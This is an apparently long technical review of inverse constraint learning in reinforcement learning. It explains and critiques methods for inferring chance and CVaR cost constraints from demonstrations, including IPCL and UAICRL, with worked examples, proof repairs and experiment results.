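A learner can also infer a chance constraint, which directly limits how often whole runs go over budget. It must find a cost function under which at least a fraction δ of the demonstrator's runs stay within the budget b, while every policy that earns more reward stays within b in less than a fraction δ of its runs.

Gaurav describes two ways to learn a limit on the probability of going over a cost budget. Both build on the method in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, which Gaurav and three colleagues designed for expected constraints.

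### Pricing out the better-paid alternatives

The method for expected constraints keeps the budget b fixed and searches for the cost c. Fixing b doesn't limit which constraints it can learn, because multiplying the cost and the budget by the same positive number leaves the constraint unchanged. Like the method of Anwar and colleagues, it alternates between a forward and an inverse step, but it also keeps every policy it finds in a set Π, which starts empty.

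After each forward step, the inverse step picks a new cost:

maximise over c: min over π in Π of E_π[G_c], subject to E_demo[G_c] ≤ b

Here E_π[G_c] is the average cumulative cost of policy π under the cost c, and "demo" means the demonstrator. The inverse step chooses c to make the lowest average cost of any policy in Π as high as possible while keeping the demonstrator within budget. It uses the lowest-cost policy because that one is closest to being acceptable.

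Suppose the truck could also visit a company D for a total reward of 3, between A's 4 and B's 2, and the recordings still show only trips to B. The learner starts with no costs, so the first forward step picks A. The inverse step then raises the cost of A above b and keeps the cost of B at or below b. The next forward step picks D, so the inverse step has to put the costs of both A and D above b. The third forward step picks B, which matches the recordings, and the learner stops.

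If the inverse step used only the latest policy, it could lower the cost of A again while raising the cost of D, and the learner would alternate between the two. Gaurav and colleagues saw this cycling on one gridworld when they removed the past policies from the inverse step.

They also prove that the full procedure ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator. The proof uses one particular cost, a rescaled copy of the reward:

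c(s, a) = b × r(s, a) / R_demo

R_demo is the demonstrator's expected total reward. Under this cost, the demonstrator's average cost is exactly b, and any policy that earns more reward has an average cost above b. Every policy in Π earns more, because the forward step could have chosen the demonstrator's policy each time but found a better one. The inverse step can therefore always find a cost that puts every policy found so far over the budget, and each round produces a new policy until one matches the demonstrator. The argument assumes that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy earns exactly as much as the demonstrator. The thesis does not list the last assumption, but the argument depends on it.

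In the truck example with b = 1, the rescaled reward assigns a cost of 2 to A, 1.5 to D and 1 to B. This is a ban on earning more than 2, and it is unrelated to the weight on board. It would explain a mediocre driver's behaviour as well as a law-abiding one's. So the proof guarantees that the learner reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour but not that it learns the demonstrator's reasons, which matters once the task changes. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find a trade-off between reducing the complexity of constraint inference and how well the result generalises.

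### The weighted mixture

The inverse step is hard to solve exactly because it maximises over costs while minimising over policies. In practice, the learner replaces the minimum over Π with an average over a mixture of the policies in Π, giving more weight to those that behave least like the demonstrator.

To measure the likeness, the learner trains a density model on the demonstrator's states and actions, which estimates how probable a state-action pair is in the demonstrations. A step counts as unlike the demonstrator if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the demonstrator's average. A trajectory's weight is the share of its steps that are unlike the demonstrator. If an agent follows the demonstrator's route for 15 of 20 steps and then takes a shortcut for the other 5, its trajectory has a weight of 0.25. A policy's weight in the mixture is the average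 weight of its trajectories.

Where the agent and the demonstrator visit the same cells, the inverse step pushes the cost up for the agent and down for the demonstrator, which slows learning. The weights reduce this conflict by giving shared behaviour less influence, so the learner can focus on the shortcut. However, the weighting made only a minor difference in tests. Replacing the minimum with a mixture also loses the convergence guarantee, because the average cost can be high even when one policy is still within budget.

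On four small test tasks, the learned costs were closer to the true ones than those from Anwar and colleagues' method. The mean squared error was 0.04 against 0.21 on one gridworld and 0.08 against 0.11 on another.

### From an average to a probability

The first of Gaurav's two ways reuses this method unchanged, with a smaller budget. It rests on a simple fact about costs that are never negative. A run that goes over budget costs more than b, and any other run costs at least 0, so the average cost is at least b times the share of runs over budget:

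b × P(G > b) ≤ E[G]

If the average cost is at most b(1 − δ), then P(G > b) is at most 1 − δ, which is the chance constraint. Gaurav credits this result to Chebyshev, but most textbooks call it Markov's inequality. To learn a chance constraint with b = 20 and δ = 0.7, one can therefore run the method for expected constraints with a budget of 20 × 0.3 = 6.

A policy can meet the chance constraint without meeting the limit on average cost. For example, a policy that costs 15 on every run never exceeds 20, so it meets the chance constraint, but its average cost is far above the limit of 6. The bound is close to exact only for an unusual kind of policy that costs nothing on most runs and barely more than b on the rest. For policies with a more ordinary spread of costs, the shortcut is much stricter than the chance constraint.

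This affects the inverse step too. Suppose the demonstrator is the one whose cost is always 15. The learner only considers cost functions under which the demonstrator averages at most 6, so it can't return the true one. It could return the true cost multiplied by 0.4, which gives the demonstrator an average of exactly 6. But a policy with a true cost of 20 on every run, which the real limit allows, would then average 8 and be forbidden.

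The shortcut also works poorly as δ approaches 1, because the budget shrinks towards 0 and a neural network's costs never add up to exactly 0.

Gaurav built a gridworld to show how the two methods differ. Forbidden cells cost 1, the budget is 0.99 and δ is 0.6, so one visit to a forbidden cell puts a run over budget, and up to 40% of runs may go over. Some starting cells lie inside the forbidden region, so some runs are over budget before the agent moves. The shortcut limits the average cost to 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. If a run that starts in the forbidden region needs two steps to get out, it costs 2, and the average stays within the limit only if fewer than one run in five starts there. The chance constraint allows two in five, because it depends only on whether a run goes over budget, not by how much. Over five training runs for each method, the direct method recovered the forbidden region,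 while the shortcut struggled to.

### Optimising the probability directly

The direct method is inverse probabilistic constraint learning (IPCL). *Inverse Probabilistic Constraint Learning* (Gaurav, 2024) describes it as the first framework for learning a probabilistic constraint from demonstrators who obey one. That claim is too broad, because McPherson and colleagues had already inferred limits on the probability of entering a bad state in one step. It is more plausible for budgets on the cumulative cost of a run.

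IPCL keeps the two alternating steps and replaces averages with probabilities. The forward step becomes:

maximise over π: E_π[R], subject to P_π(G_c ≤ b) ≥ δ

R is the total reward. The learner again adds the resulting policy to Π, and the inverse step becomes:

maximise over c: min over π in Π of P_π(G_c > b), subject to P_demo(G_c ≤ b) ≥ δ

So the inverse step looks for a cost under which earlier policies go over budget as often as possible, while the demonstrator stays within budget with probability at least δ. As before, the practical version replaces the minimum with the weighted mixture.

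Neural networks learn by following gradients, and a probability of staying within budget has an awkward one. The probability is the average of an indicator that is 1 for a run within budget and 0 for a run over it. Changing the cost of a run from 25 to 24 when the budget is 20 leaves the indicator at 0, so the learner gets no signal that it is moving in the right direction. Gaurav replaces the indicator with a smooth curve:

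h(G) = ½ − ½ × (G − b) / √((G − b)² + ε)

With b = 20 and ε = 1, a run that costs 15 scores 0.99, a run that costs 19 scores 0.85, and one that costs 20 scores 0.5. Runs costing 21 and 25 score 0.15 and 0.01. As ε shrinks, the curve approaches the indicator.

Gaurav prefers this curve to the more common logistic one because it flattens out more slowly. At a cost of 30, which is ten over budget, its slope is about 0.0005, compared with about 4 billionths for a logistic curve equally steep at the budget. So the learner can still use a run that is far over budget.

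Choosing ε involves a compromise. In the gridworld, a run with one visit to a forbidden cell costs 1, just 0.01 over the budget of 0.99. If ε is 0.01, the curve scores this run at 0.45, as though it were almost half within budget. Reducing ε to one millionth lowers the score to 0.002, but then the slope is almost zero for a run that costs 5.

### Two gradients, one with an extra term

The learner needs the gradient of the smoothed probability twice, once to change the policy and once to change the cost. For the weights w of the cost network it is:

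∇_w P(G ≤ b) = −(ε/2) × E[∇_w G / ((G − b)² + ε)^(3/2)]

The denominator is smallest when a run's cost G is close to the budget b, so these runs get the most weight. This makes sense because a small change in cost can move them over or under the budget.

For the weights θ of the policy, Gaurav derives two terms:

∇_θ P(G ≤ b) = E[h(G) × Σ ∇_θ log π(a | s)] − (ε/2) × E[∇_θ G / ((G − b)² + ε)^(3/2)]

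The sum is over the steps of a run. The first term is standard in reinforcement learning. The learner tries out the policy and makes actions from runs that stayed within budget more likely relative to actions from runs that didn't. This term uses h only as a score, so it needs no smoothing and would also work with the plain indicator.

The second term shouldn't be there. The cost of a completed run depends on its states and actions and on the cost network, not on the policy's weights, so ∇_θ G is zero. Gaurav obtains a nonzero value with the reparameterisation trick, which rewrites each random action as a function of the policy's weights and independent noise. The trick is a valid way to compute the gradient, but it is an alternative to the first term, so adding the two counts some of the policy's influence twice. In a one-step task with continuous actions, the sum is on average exactly double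 the correct gradient, which still points the right way. In longer tasks, it gives too much weight to an action's immediate cost compared with the costs it leads to later.

The mistake probably had little effect on the experiments. Of the tasks described below, only CartPole has a learned cost that depends directly on the action. In the others, the cost depends on position, or on speed and distance to the car in front, so the extra term is zero if the learner treats the visited states as given.

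### Enforcing δ with penalties

Each step has a constraint, which the learner enforces with a penalty that is zero while the constraint holds. Gaurav chose penalties because the usual alternative, a multiplier that adjusts during training, oscillated when the team tried it on the inverse step of the earlier method.

In the forward step, the learner alternates between two kinds of update. The first changes the policy to reduce max(0, δ − P_π(G ≤ b)), which moves the policy back towards meeting the constraint when too many runs go over budget. The second uses PPO, a standard algorithm, to increase the policy's reward and ignores the cost. A reward update can break the constraint, so the learner relies on frequent updates of the first kind to correct the policy.

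In the inverse step, the learner minimises a single loss:

L(c) = −P_mix(G_c > b) + λ × max(0, δ − P_demo(G_c ≤ b))

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, and "mix" stands for the weighted mixture. (One displayed equation in the thesis has the wrong sign on the first term and the agent's policy in place of the demonstrator in the second. The listing of the algorithm has both right.)

Suppose there are 50 demonstrations, δ is 0.7, and 40 of them are within budget under the current cost. The penalty is zero, so the learner can raise costs to push the mixture over budget. If this leaves only 30 demonstrations within budget, the satisfied share is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.1λ. With λ = 15, which Gaurav used on the gridworld, CartPole and the highway data, the penalty is 1.5. The first term is at most 1, so the objective is higher under the earlier cost.

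For the two simulated robots, however, IPCL used λ = 1, which made the requirement that the demonstrator satisfy the learned constraint at level δ much weaker. With this setting, the learner can gain by putting another tenth of the demonstrations over budget, as long as this also puts more than a tenth of the mixture over budget.

### Testing the convergence proof

Gaurav presents a proof that the exact version of IPCL, which takes the minimum over Π and uses no smoothing, ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator. In the copy of the thesis on the website of the University of Waterloo's computer science school, the last step of this proof has a gap. The abstract in the university's thesis repository lists convergence guarantees for both the expected and the probabilistic method.

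The proof works by contradiction. When the procedure stops producing new policies, the last policy π* is in Π and satisfies the current constraint, so it goes over budget with probability at most 1 − δ. It follows that no cost available to the inverse step can make every policy in Π go over budget with probability above 1 − δ. The proof then assumes that π* is not the demonstrator's policy and tries to construct such a cost. It uses a constant cost of (b + ε)(1 − γ) in every state, where ε is now any small positive number. Over an endless run, the discounted total is b + ε, so every policy goes over budget every time.

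But under the constant cost, the demonstrator also has probability 0 of staying within budget. The inverse step may only choose costs under which that probability is at least δ, so it can't choose the constant cost, and the contradiction disappears. The last step never uses the assumption that π* differs from the demonstrator's policy, so if it were valid, it would also prove that the procedure can't end at that policy.

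Putting the true cost in place of the constant one repairs the argument:

1. The demonstrator respects the true limit, so the true cost is available to the inverse step.
2. Every policy in Π earns at least as much as the demonstrator, because the demonstrator's policy satisfied the constraint in every forward step.
3. If the demonstrator's policy is the only best one under the true cost, b and δ, then any other policy that earns as much must break the true limit. It goes over budget with a probability above 1 − δ.
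4. So as long as Π does not contain the demonstrator's policy, the inverse step can rule out everything found so far. Each round finds a new policy, and since there are finitely many, the search reaches the demonstrator's.

The repair adds conditions that the theorem doesn't state. The first forward step must start from a cost that the demonstrator satisfies, such as zero everywhere, and the learner must stop when its policy matches the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's policy must also be the unique optimum for some cost at the b and δ that the learner assumes. This holds if the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one and the learner has the right values of b and δ.

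The proof for expected constraints needs weaker assumptions because a rescaled reward always works there. This approach fails for constraints on probability, because a policy can have a higher average reward than the demonstrator and still exceed a given total less often, for example by getting a very high reward on a few runs.

Even with the repair, the theorem is only about matching behaviour, and a cost other than the true one may produce the same policy. The theorem also doesn't cover the program that Gaurav ran, which used the mixture, the smoothed indicator and a limited number of sampled runs.

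### What the experiments measured

Gaurav compared the shortcut, IPCL and UAICRL, a CVaR-based method from other researchers, on four simulated tasks. In a 7 × 7 gridworld, the direct route to the goal passes through forbidden cells. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole while moving to a low-cost part of its track. Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated walking robots that must keep one position coordinate at or above −1. The demonstrators were programs that Gaurav had trained under the true cost. Each method had five training runs per task.

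Each cell below gives the averages for the shortcut, IPCL and UAICRL, in that order.

| Task | b and δ | Error in the learned cost | Dissimilarity to the demonstrator | Share of runs within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.99, 0.6 | 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.37 | 1.24 / 0.57 / 4.07 | 0.86 / 0.72 / 0.00 |
| CartPole | 20, 0.7 | 0.33 / 0.17 / 0.59 | 4.86 / 3.10 / 3.04 | 0.95 / 0.71 / 1.00 |
| Ant | 15, 0.7 | 0.02 / 0.13 / 0.22 | 3.67 / 2.75 / 3.20 | 0.85 / 0.72 / 0.00 |
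| HalfCheetah | 15, 0.5 | 0.16 / 0.08 / 0.31 | 7.33 / 6.62 / 13.08 | 0.72 / 0.61 / 0.00 |

The error is the mean squared difference between the learned cost and the true cost over a grid of states and actions. If true costs lie between 0 and 1, a network that outputs one half everywhere has an error of at most 0.25, so an error above 0.25 is poor. The dissimilarity measures how much the agent's pattern of state visits differs from the demonstrator's.

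Gaurav concludes that IPCL finds more accurate costs than the shortcut, but it was clearly more accurate on only one of the four tasks, CartPole. IPCL also had lower error on the gridworld and HalfCheetah. However, the gridworld errors were almost equal, and on HalfCheetah the shortcut's error varied by ±0.15 between runs, which is larger than the gap between the methods. On Ant, the shortcut was more accurate.

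IPCL's behaviour was closer than the shortcut's to the demonstrator's on all four tasks, though results again varied widely between runs. On CartPole and the robots, the shortcut used an off-the-shelf program for the forward step, while IPCL used a modified version of Gaurav's own. Gaurav notes that the dissimilarity depends on the forward step as well as on the learned cost, so the comparison on these tasks doesn't isolate the effect of the learned cost.

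The share of runs within budget is the result that best fits the theory. The shortcut overshoots its target everywhere. On CartPole, it keeps 95% of runs within budget against a target of 70%, while IPCL keeps 71%. This is expected, because IPCL enforces the probability itself instead of a stricter condition on the average.

Some trained policies missed the target of 0.7, which these averages don't show. On Ant, IPCL's share averaged 0.72 with a spread of ±0.32 over five training runs. Five shares between 0.7 and 1 can't have that average and that spread, so at least one policy must have fallen below 0.7. The same reasoning shows at least one miss for IPCL on CartPole, and for the shortcut on both the gridworld and HalfCheetah.

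The shares are also measured under each method's own learned cost, so they show whether the agent obeys the learned constraint. An agent could obey that constraint perfectly and still break the demonstrator's real limit if the learned cost is wrong.

UAICRL met its target on only one task, and on the other three none of its runs were within budget. Gaurav points out that its designers intended it for CVaR, while the test used it for a limit on the probability of going over budget. Its learned costs were also less sharp on the robots, and small costs spread over many steps add up. With γ = 0.99 and runs of 500 steps, a cost of 0.15 on every step uses up nearly all of the budget of 15. The zeros may therefore reflect how UAICRL's costs were scaled more than how its agents behaved. On Ant, its agent was closer to the demonstrator than the shortcut's agent was.

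The robot tasks were easier because the cost network received only the coordinate that the limit applies to, so it didn't have to learn which of the robot's many measurements mattered. When Gaurav gave the method for expected constraints all the measurements, the learned cost no longer resembled the true step at −1, and the dissimilarity rose from 3.43 to 5.20 on HalfCheetah and from 2.49 to 2.95 on Ant.

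### Highway drivers and the choice of δ

The last experiment used about 100 recorded drives from HighD, a dataset of traffic on German motorways filmed by drones. The cost depended on a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. From these data, the method for expected constraints had already learned the sensible rule that a car travelling at 20 metres per second should stay roughly 60 to 80 metres behind the next one, measured from centre to centre.

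For IPCL, Gaurav set the budget b to 0.1 and tried δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. With a budget this small, a drive exceeds the limit almost as soon as it enters a region with any real cost. The learned forbidden region overlapped with the recorded driving at δ = 0.5 but not at δ = 0.9.

A lower δ gives a larger forbidden region, even though a higher δ is supposed to be stricter, because δ appears in both steps. In the inverse step, a higher δ restricts the learner more. At 0.9, the learned cost has to keep nine in ten recorded drives within budget, so it can assign hardly any cost to what the drivers did. At 0.5, it can treat the behaviour of up to half of the drives as violations. In the forward step, a lower δ allows more of the agent's runs to go over budget, so the agent also has more freedom to enter the forbidden region.

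Nobody knows the true limit that these drivers observed, so the error in the learned limit cannot be calculated. The agents' driving was similar at both settings but did not closely match the recordings.

IPCL learns only the cost from the demonstrations, and b and δ must be chosen before training. In the four simulated tasks, the learner received the same b and δ that Gaurav had used to train the demonstrator, so the results show how well the method finds a cost when the tolerated violation rate is given. In a separate CartPole test with δ set to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the learned costs differed, but the agents still behaved much like the same demonstrator. Gaurav lists the need to set δ in advance as a limitation and gives only rough advice on choosing it. A low δ is easy to satisfy but of little practical use, while a very high one may be impossible to meet in a random environment, where some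 runs go over budget whatever the agent does.

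## How is a limit on the average of the worst outcomes, CVaR, used?

Unlike a chance constraint, a limit on CVaR accounts for how far a run goes over budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a budget of 25 whose cost is 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. The policy meets a chance constraint with δ = 0.9, and its mean cost of 10 is within budget, but its CVaR with α = 0.1 is 100, four times the budget. A limit on CVaR therefore gives an agent a reason to reduce the cost of its bad runs, even when it can't make them rarer.

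### Two formulas for the same number

Chow and colleagues express CVaR as the lowest value of ν + E[max(G − ν, 0)] / α over all thresholds ν. Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced this formula for investment portfolios in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000).

Suppose a run costs 0 with probability 0.7, 10 with probability 0.2 and 50 with probability 0.1, and α is 0.25. The worst quarter of runs is all the runs that cost 50 and three quarters of those that cost 10, so its average is (0.1 × 50 + 0.15 × 10) / 0.25 = 26. The formula gives the same value at its minimum, ν = 10, compared with 28 at ν = 0 and 32 at ν = 20.

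Raising ν by one adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(G > ν) / α from the second, so it lowers the total as long as more than a share α of runs, here a quarter, have a cost above ν. The minimum is therefore at the cost that only the worst quarter of runs exceed, which is 10. This is the value at risk, or VaR, and a limit on it is a chance constraint.

The second formula is the risk envelope from the work on drivers, written as a set of weights ξ on the outcomes:

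CVaR(G, α) = max over ξ of E[ξ G], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α as a budget for perturbing the probabilities. In the example, α = 0.25 lets us make any outcome up to four times as likely. The average is highest when we raise the probability of a cost of 50 from 0.1 to 0.4 and give the remaining 0.6 to the cost of 10. This average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26, as before.

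The two formulas agree because, for any permitted weights and any ν,

E[ξ G] = ν + E[ξ (G − ν)] ≤ ν + E[max(G − ν, 0)] / α

No reweighted average can exceed any value of the first formula. Both reach 26, so 26 is the largest reweighted average and the smallest value of the first formula.

### Why the cost already incurred matters

The forward step must now maximise reward while keeping CVaR(G, α) within b. This is harder than limiting the average, because the best action can depend on the cost already accumulated in the run.

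Suppose a delivery robot has an unavoidable accident, with a cost of 10, in one run out of ten. It then reaches a junction, where a slow route earns a reward of 1 at no cost and a quick route earns 2 at a cost of 3. The CVaR budget is 10 and α is 0.1. If the robot always takes the quick route, its worst tenth of runs cost 13, which breaks the limit. If it always takes the slow route, it meets the limit and earns 1. If it takes the quick route only when there has been no accident, 90% of runs cost 3 and the rest cost 10, so CVaR is exactly 10 and the average reward is 1.9.

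A policy whose only input is the robot's position can't do this, because the junction looks the same either way. Under a limit on average cost, what happened before the junction wouldn't matter, because the quick route adds 3 to the average cost of the runs that take it in either case.

Chow and colleagues, who laid the foundations for learning under a CVaR constraint, add a number to the state that tracks the remaining allowance. It starts at ν and falls by the cost of each step (with an adjustment for discounting). If it is negative when the run ends, the agent receives a penalty equal to the overshoot times m/α, where m sets how heavily breaking the limit is penalized. In the example, with ν = 10, the robot reaches the junction with an allowance of 10 or 0. After an accident, the quick route overshoots by 3 and incurs a penalty of 30m, which outweighs the extra reward of 1 if m is above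 1/30. With the allowance in the state and the penalty in the reward, standard reinforcement learning can handle the problem.

The algorithm adjusts ν, the policy and m together. It adjusts ν fastest and m slowest, so that each can treat the slower ones as fixed, and Chow and colleagues prove that the process converges to a locally optimal policy. This approach, known as Lagrangian relaxation, provides a scarce safety signal because the penalty arrives only at the end of a run and only if the run overshoots ν. With α = 0.05, about 19 runs in 20 carry no penalty once ν has settled. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports that practitioners often have to cap rewards or design special training schedules to cope with this.

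Another method tracks the risk level instead of the running cost. In the robot example, the worst-case weights make the accident ten times as likely, so the risk level after an accident is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the robot should minimize its average cost from then on. The method is attractive because the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, while the running cost has no upper limit. However, in 2023 other researchers found cases where it returns the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand trace the failures to weights that are worst for individual steps but inconsistent over the whole run. They also construct a task in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level. In inverse constraint learning, someone who doesn't know the demonstrator's α therefore can't expect one forward step to cover all the candidate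 values.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, object that earlier work, including that of Chow and colleagues, doesn't show how solutions of the Lagrangian problem relate to those of the original one. Their relaxation is exact if some policy can meet the limit with a margin over a range of thresholds. To get this result, they apply the risk measure to single steps instead of whole runs, which changes what the limit means. Suppose two robots each make ten runs of ten steps and have ten costly steps in total, each costing 1. The first robot has one costly step in every run, and the second has all ten in the same run. Ignoring discounting, the two are equally risky by the per-step measure, but CVaR over whole runs with α = 0.1 is 1 for the first robot and 10 for the second.

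### Predicting the whole distribution of costs

Many newer methods train a critic, a network that predicts future cost, to output a distribution instead of an average. According to *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), an early method, WCSAC, assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which makes CVaR easy to compute but fits poorly if the costs have several peaks or a heavy tail. Later methods predict a set of quantiles and average the highest ones to estimate CVaR.

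These estimates become less reliable as α shrinks. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that the error in CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error of the quantiles divided by √α, so at α = 0.1 the CVaR error can be up to about three times the quantile error. They also show that, with accurate predictions, keeping the mean at or below 25 guarantees only that CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 250.

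Their method adjusts the weight on cost according to the CVaR of recent complete runs, so that errors in the critic don't affect the weight. Using the CVaR instead of the mean matters for a policy like the one in Tetteh and Fleming's example, which has a mean of 10, a CVaR of 100 and a budget of 25. A weight based on the mean would fall, while one based on the CVaR would rise.

Even so, controlling the tail is difficult. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods that limit average cost on three simulated navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of runs had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. They then tried four stricter approaches, including quantile critics, on tasks with many hazards, but reward fell towards zero before the tail came within budget. On simulated walking and running robots, several methods met the limit without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control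 works when the agent can often produce runs that are both safe and well rewarded. However, at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task may explain the results.

Caution can also prevent an agent from finding a good policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a maze with a CVaR limit of 5 at α = 0.05. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always has a cost of 4. With a guard in 15% of runs, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which is under the limit, so only a risk-averse agent should avoid it. WCSAC learned to take the long route in 60% of its training runs, and in only 30% when the guard appeared less often. In the other training runs, it could get stuck and take neither route.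 Adding a bonus for exploring uncertain areas raised the success rates to 100% and 80%.

These failures matter for inverse constraint learning because the inverse step assumes that the forward step worked. If failed training leads an agent into a dangerous area that the demonstrator avoids, the learner raises the cost there, even if the cost was already right, because it only compares where the two go.

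### UAICRL: caution in one step, doubt in the other

The main method that uses CVaR to infer constraints is UAICRL, which Xu and Liu (2024) presented in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and Gaurav compared with IPCL. Its forward step handles uncertainty from randomness in the environment, and its inverse step handles uncertainty from the learner's limited knowledge. As in the method of Anwar and colleagues, a network gives each state-action pair a feasibility φ, and the cost is 1 − φ.

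**The distribution of costs.** In the forward step, a critic predicts 64 quantiles of the future cost from each state. It learns by quantile regression, which penalises errors unequally. For the 0.9 quantile, a prediction that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is equally far too high, so the prediction settles where 90% of outcomes lie below it. The training target comes from the distributional Bellman equation:

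Z(s) = C(s, A) + γ Z(S′)

The random future cost from state s, Z(s), has the same distribution as C + γZ(S′), where C is the cost of the current step, γ is the discount factor and S′ is the random next state. If a step has no cost but leads with probability 0.1 to a state with a future cost of 10, and otherwise to a state with no future cost, then with γ = 0.9, Z(s) is 9 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. An ordinary critic would store only the mean, 0.9.

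Xu and Liu update the policy using PPO with a penalty on cost, to maximise reward plus a bonus for unpredictability while keeping the CVaR of cumulative cost within a limit. The cost signal for each step is its immediate cost plus the discounted CVaR of the next state's future cost, minus the CVaR of the current state's future cost. The algorithm smooths this signal over later steps.

This signal only approximates the stated limit. It measures risk from the current state onwards and the state contains no record of past cost, so at the delivery robot's junction it would treat a run with an accident and a run without one alike. The algorithm also adjusts the price according to average cost, unlike that of Keswani and colleagues. (As printed, the update would lower the price when cost is too high, which must be a slip.)

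With a budget of 10⁻⁸, the exact limit hardly depends on α, because any policy whose mean cost is within the budget has a CVaR of at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ at α = 0.25. In this implementation, α therefore matters mainly through the cost signal, which determines how strongly the algorithm discourages actions with a small chance of a high cost.

In the inverse step, the learner again raises φ where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where the policy goes. Xu and Liu add a term for trajectories unlike any in the data. The term is based on mutual information, which here measures how much the network would learn from being told whether a trajectory was feasible.

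To estimate uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, the learner makes several predictions with different parts of the network switched off at random, a technique called dropout. It then takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose there are two predictions. If both give a feasibility of 0.5, both entropies are 1 bit and the difference is 0, because the predictions agree that the case is equally likely to be feasible or infeasible. If one gives 0 and the other gives 1, the average is still 0.5, but each prediction has an entropy of 0, so the difference is 1 bit. This disagreement is a sign that the network lacks knowledge about the case.

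Xu and Liu treat the first entropy as fixed by the data and try to reduce it by adding more trajectories. The training objective includes only the second entropy and rewards higher values of it. In practice, this pushes φ towards one half on unfamiliar trajectories, which discourages confident predictions about them.

The extra trajectories come from a flow network, which models trajectories as water running through pipes. The network assigns a flow to each action in each state, and training makes the flow into a state match the flow out of it. Flow drains out at the final states of recorded trajectories, which have a value of 1, while all other states have a value of 0. Choosing actions in proportion to their flow then produces new trajectories that tend to end where recorded ones ended.

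The learner trains one flow network on the demonstrations and another on the policy's runs. It labels trajectories from the first network feasible and those from the second infeasible, without checking the routes they take. If the demonstrator and a rule-breaking agent reach the same goal, the first network could generate a shortcut through a forbidden area, and the learner would label it feasible.

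### What the UAICRL experiments found

Xu and Liu measured the violation rate, which is the share of runs that break the true constraint, and the feasible reward, which is the reward collected before the first violation. They compared UAICRL with four baselines:

- the method of Anwar and colleagues
- VICRL, which represents each feasibility as a probability distribution
- a binary classifier that separates the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's
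- GACL, which subtracts a learned penalty from the reward

The first tests used three 7 × 7 gridworlds in which the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one with probability 0.01 or 0.001. UAICRL had the lowest violation rate in all six cases and the highest feasible reward in five. At the higher noise level, UAICRL broke the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs on the three gridworlds, compared with 53%, 33% and 63% for the method of Anwar and colleagues.

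At a noise level of 0.001, UAICRL broke the constraint in 38% of runs on the third board, although a 20-step run has only a 2% chance of including any random action. Most of these violations must therefore come from a wrong constraint or a badly trained policy.

The next tests used five simulated robots, each with a forbidden region, and added random noise to the robots' movements. The learner had 10 demonstrations for Half-Cheetah and 50 for each of the others. The table shows averages over four training runs at the highest noise level, 0.1. Each baseline figure is the best result from any of the four baseline methods, so the rate and the reward may come from different methods.

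| Task | α in UAICRL | Violation rate, UAICRL | Violation rate, best baseline | Feasible reward, UAICRL | Feasible reward, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 1,714 | 615 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1,314 | 965 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 400 | 222 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 177 | 106 |
| Pendulum | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

UAICRL earned the highest reward on all five tasks but clearly reduced violations on only two, Half-Cheetah and Pendulum. Those two tasks used α = 0.25, and the other three used α = 0.95. Under Xu and Liu's definition, which caps the weights at 1/α, CVaR at α = 0.95 is the average of the worst 95% of outcomes. For costs that are never negative, this average is at most about 5% above the mean, so UAICRL was almost neutral to risk on those three tasks. Its higher rewards there probably come from the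 distributional critic or the generated data. The results fit the idea that caution reduces violations, but five tasks are few, and no method violated the constraint on Walker.

Xu and Liu also gave the agents the true constraint, so that only the forward step mattered. Using CVaR at 0.25 then led to fewer violations than using the mean in most cases, though it sometimes made the agent too cautious to earn much reward. This is the clearest evidence for the risk-sensitive step. In a second test, removing the generated data hurt performance on Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker but made less difference on Swimmer and Pendulum. Xu and Liu attribute this to Swimmer and Pendulum having fewer measurements and controls, so the same number of demonstrations covers more of the possible situations.

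More noise didn't always make results worse. Xu and Liu suggest that the critic barely detects very small noise, so the agent doesn't learn to keep its distance from the forbidden region.

On the HighD motorway data, the learner had to learn a speed limit of 40 metres per second while noise disturbed the car's controls. UAICRL earned the highest reward with a low violation rate. GACL violated the limit least but drove too cautiously to earn much reward.

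None of these tests varied the demonstrator's attitude to risk. An agent also scores better on violation rate the less often it breaks the constraint, even if the demonstrator broke it more often, so the results don't show whether UAICRL copies the demonstrator's tolerance for risk.

### When the learner is more cautious than the demonstrator

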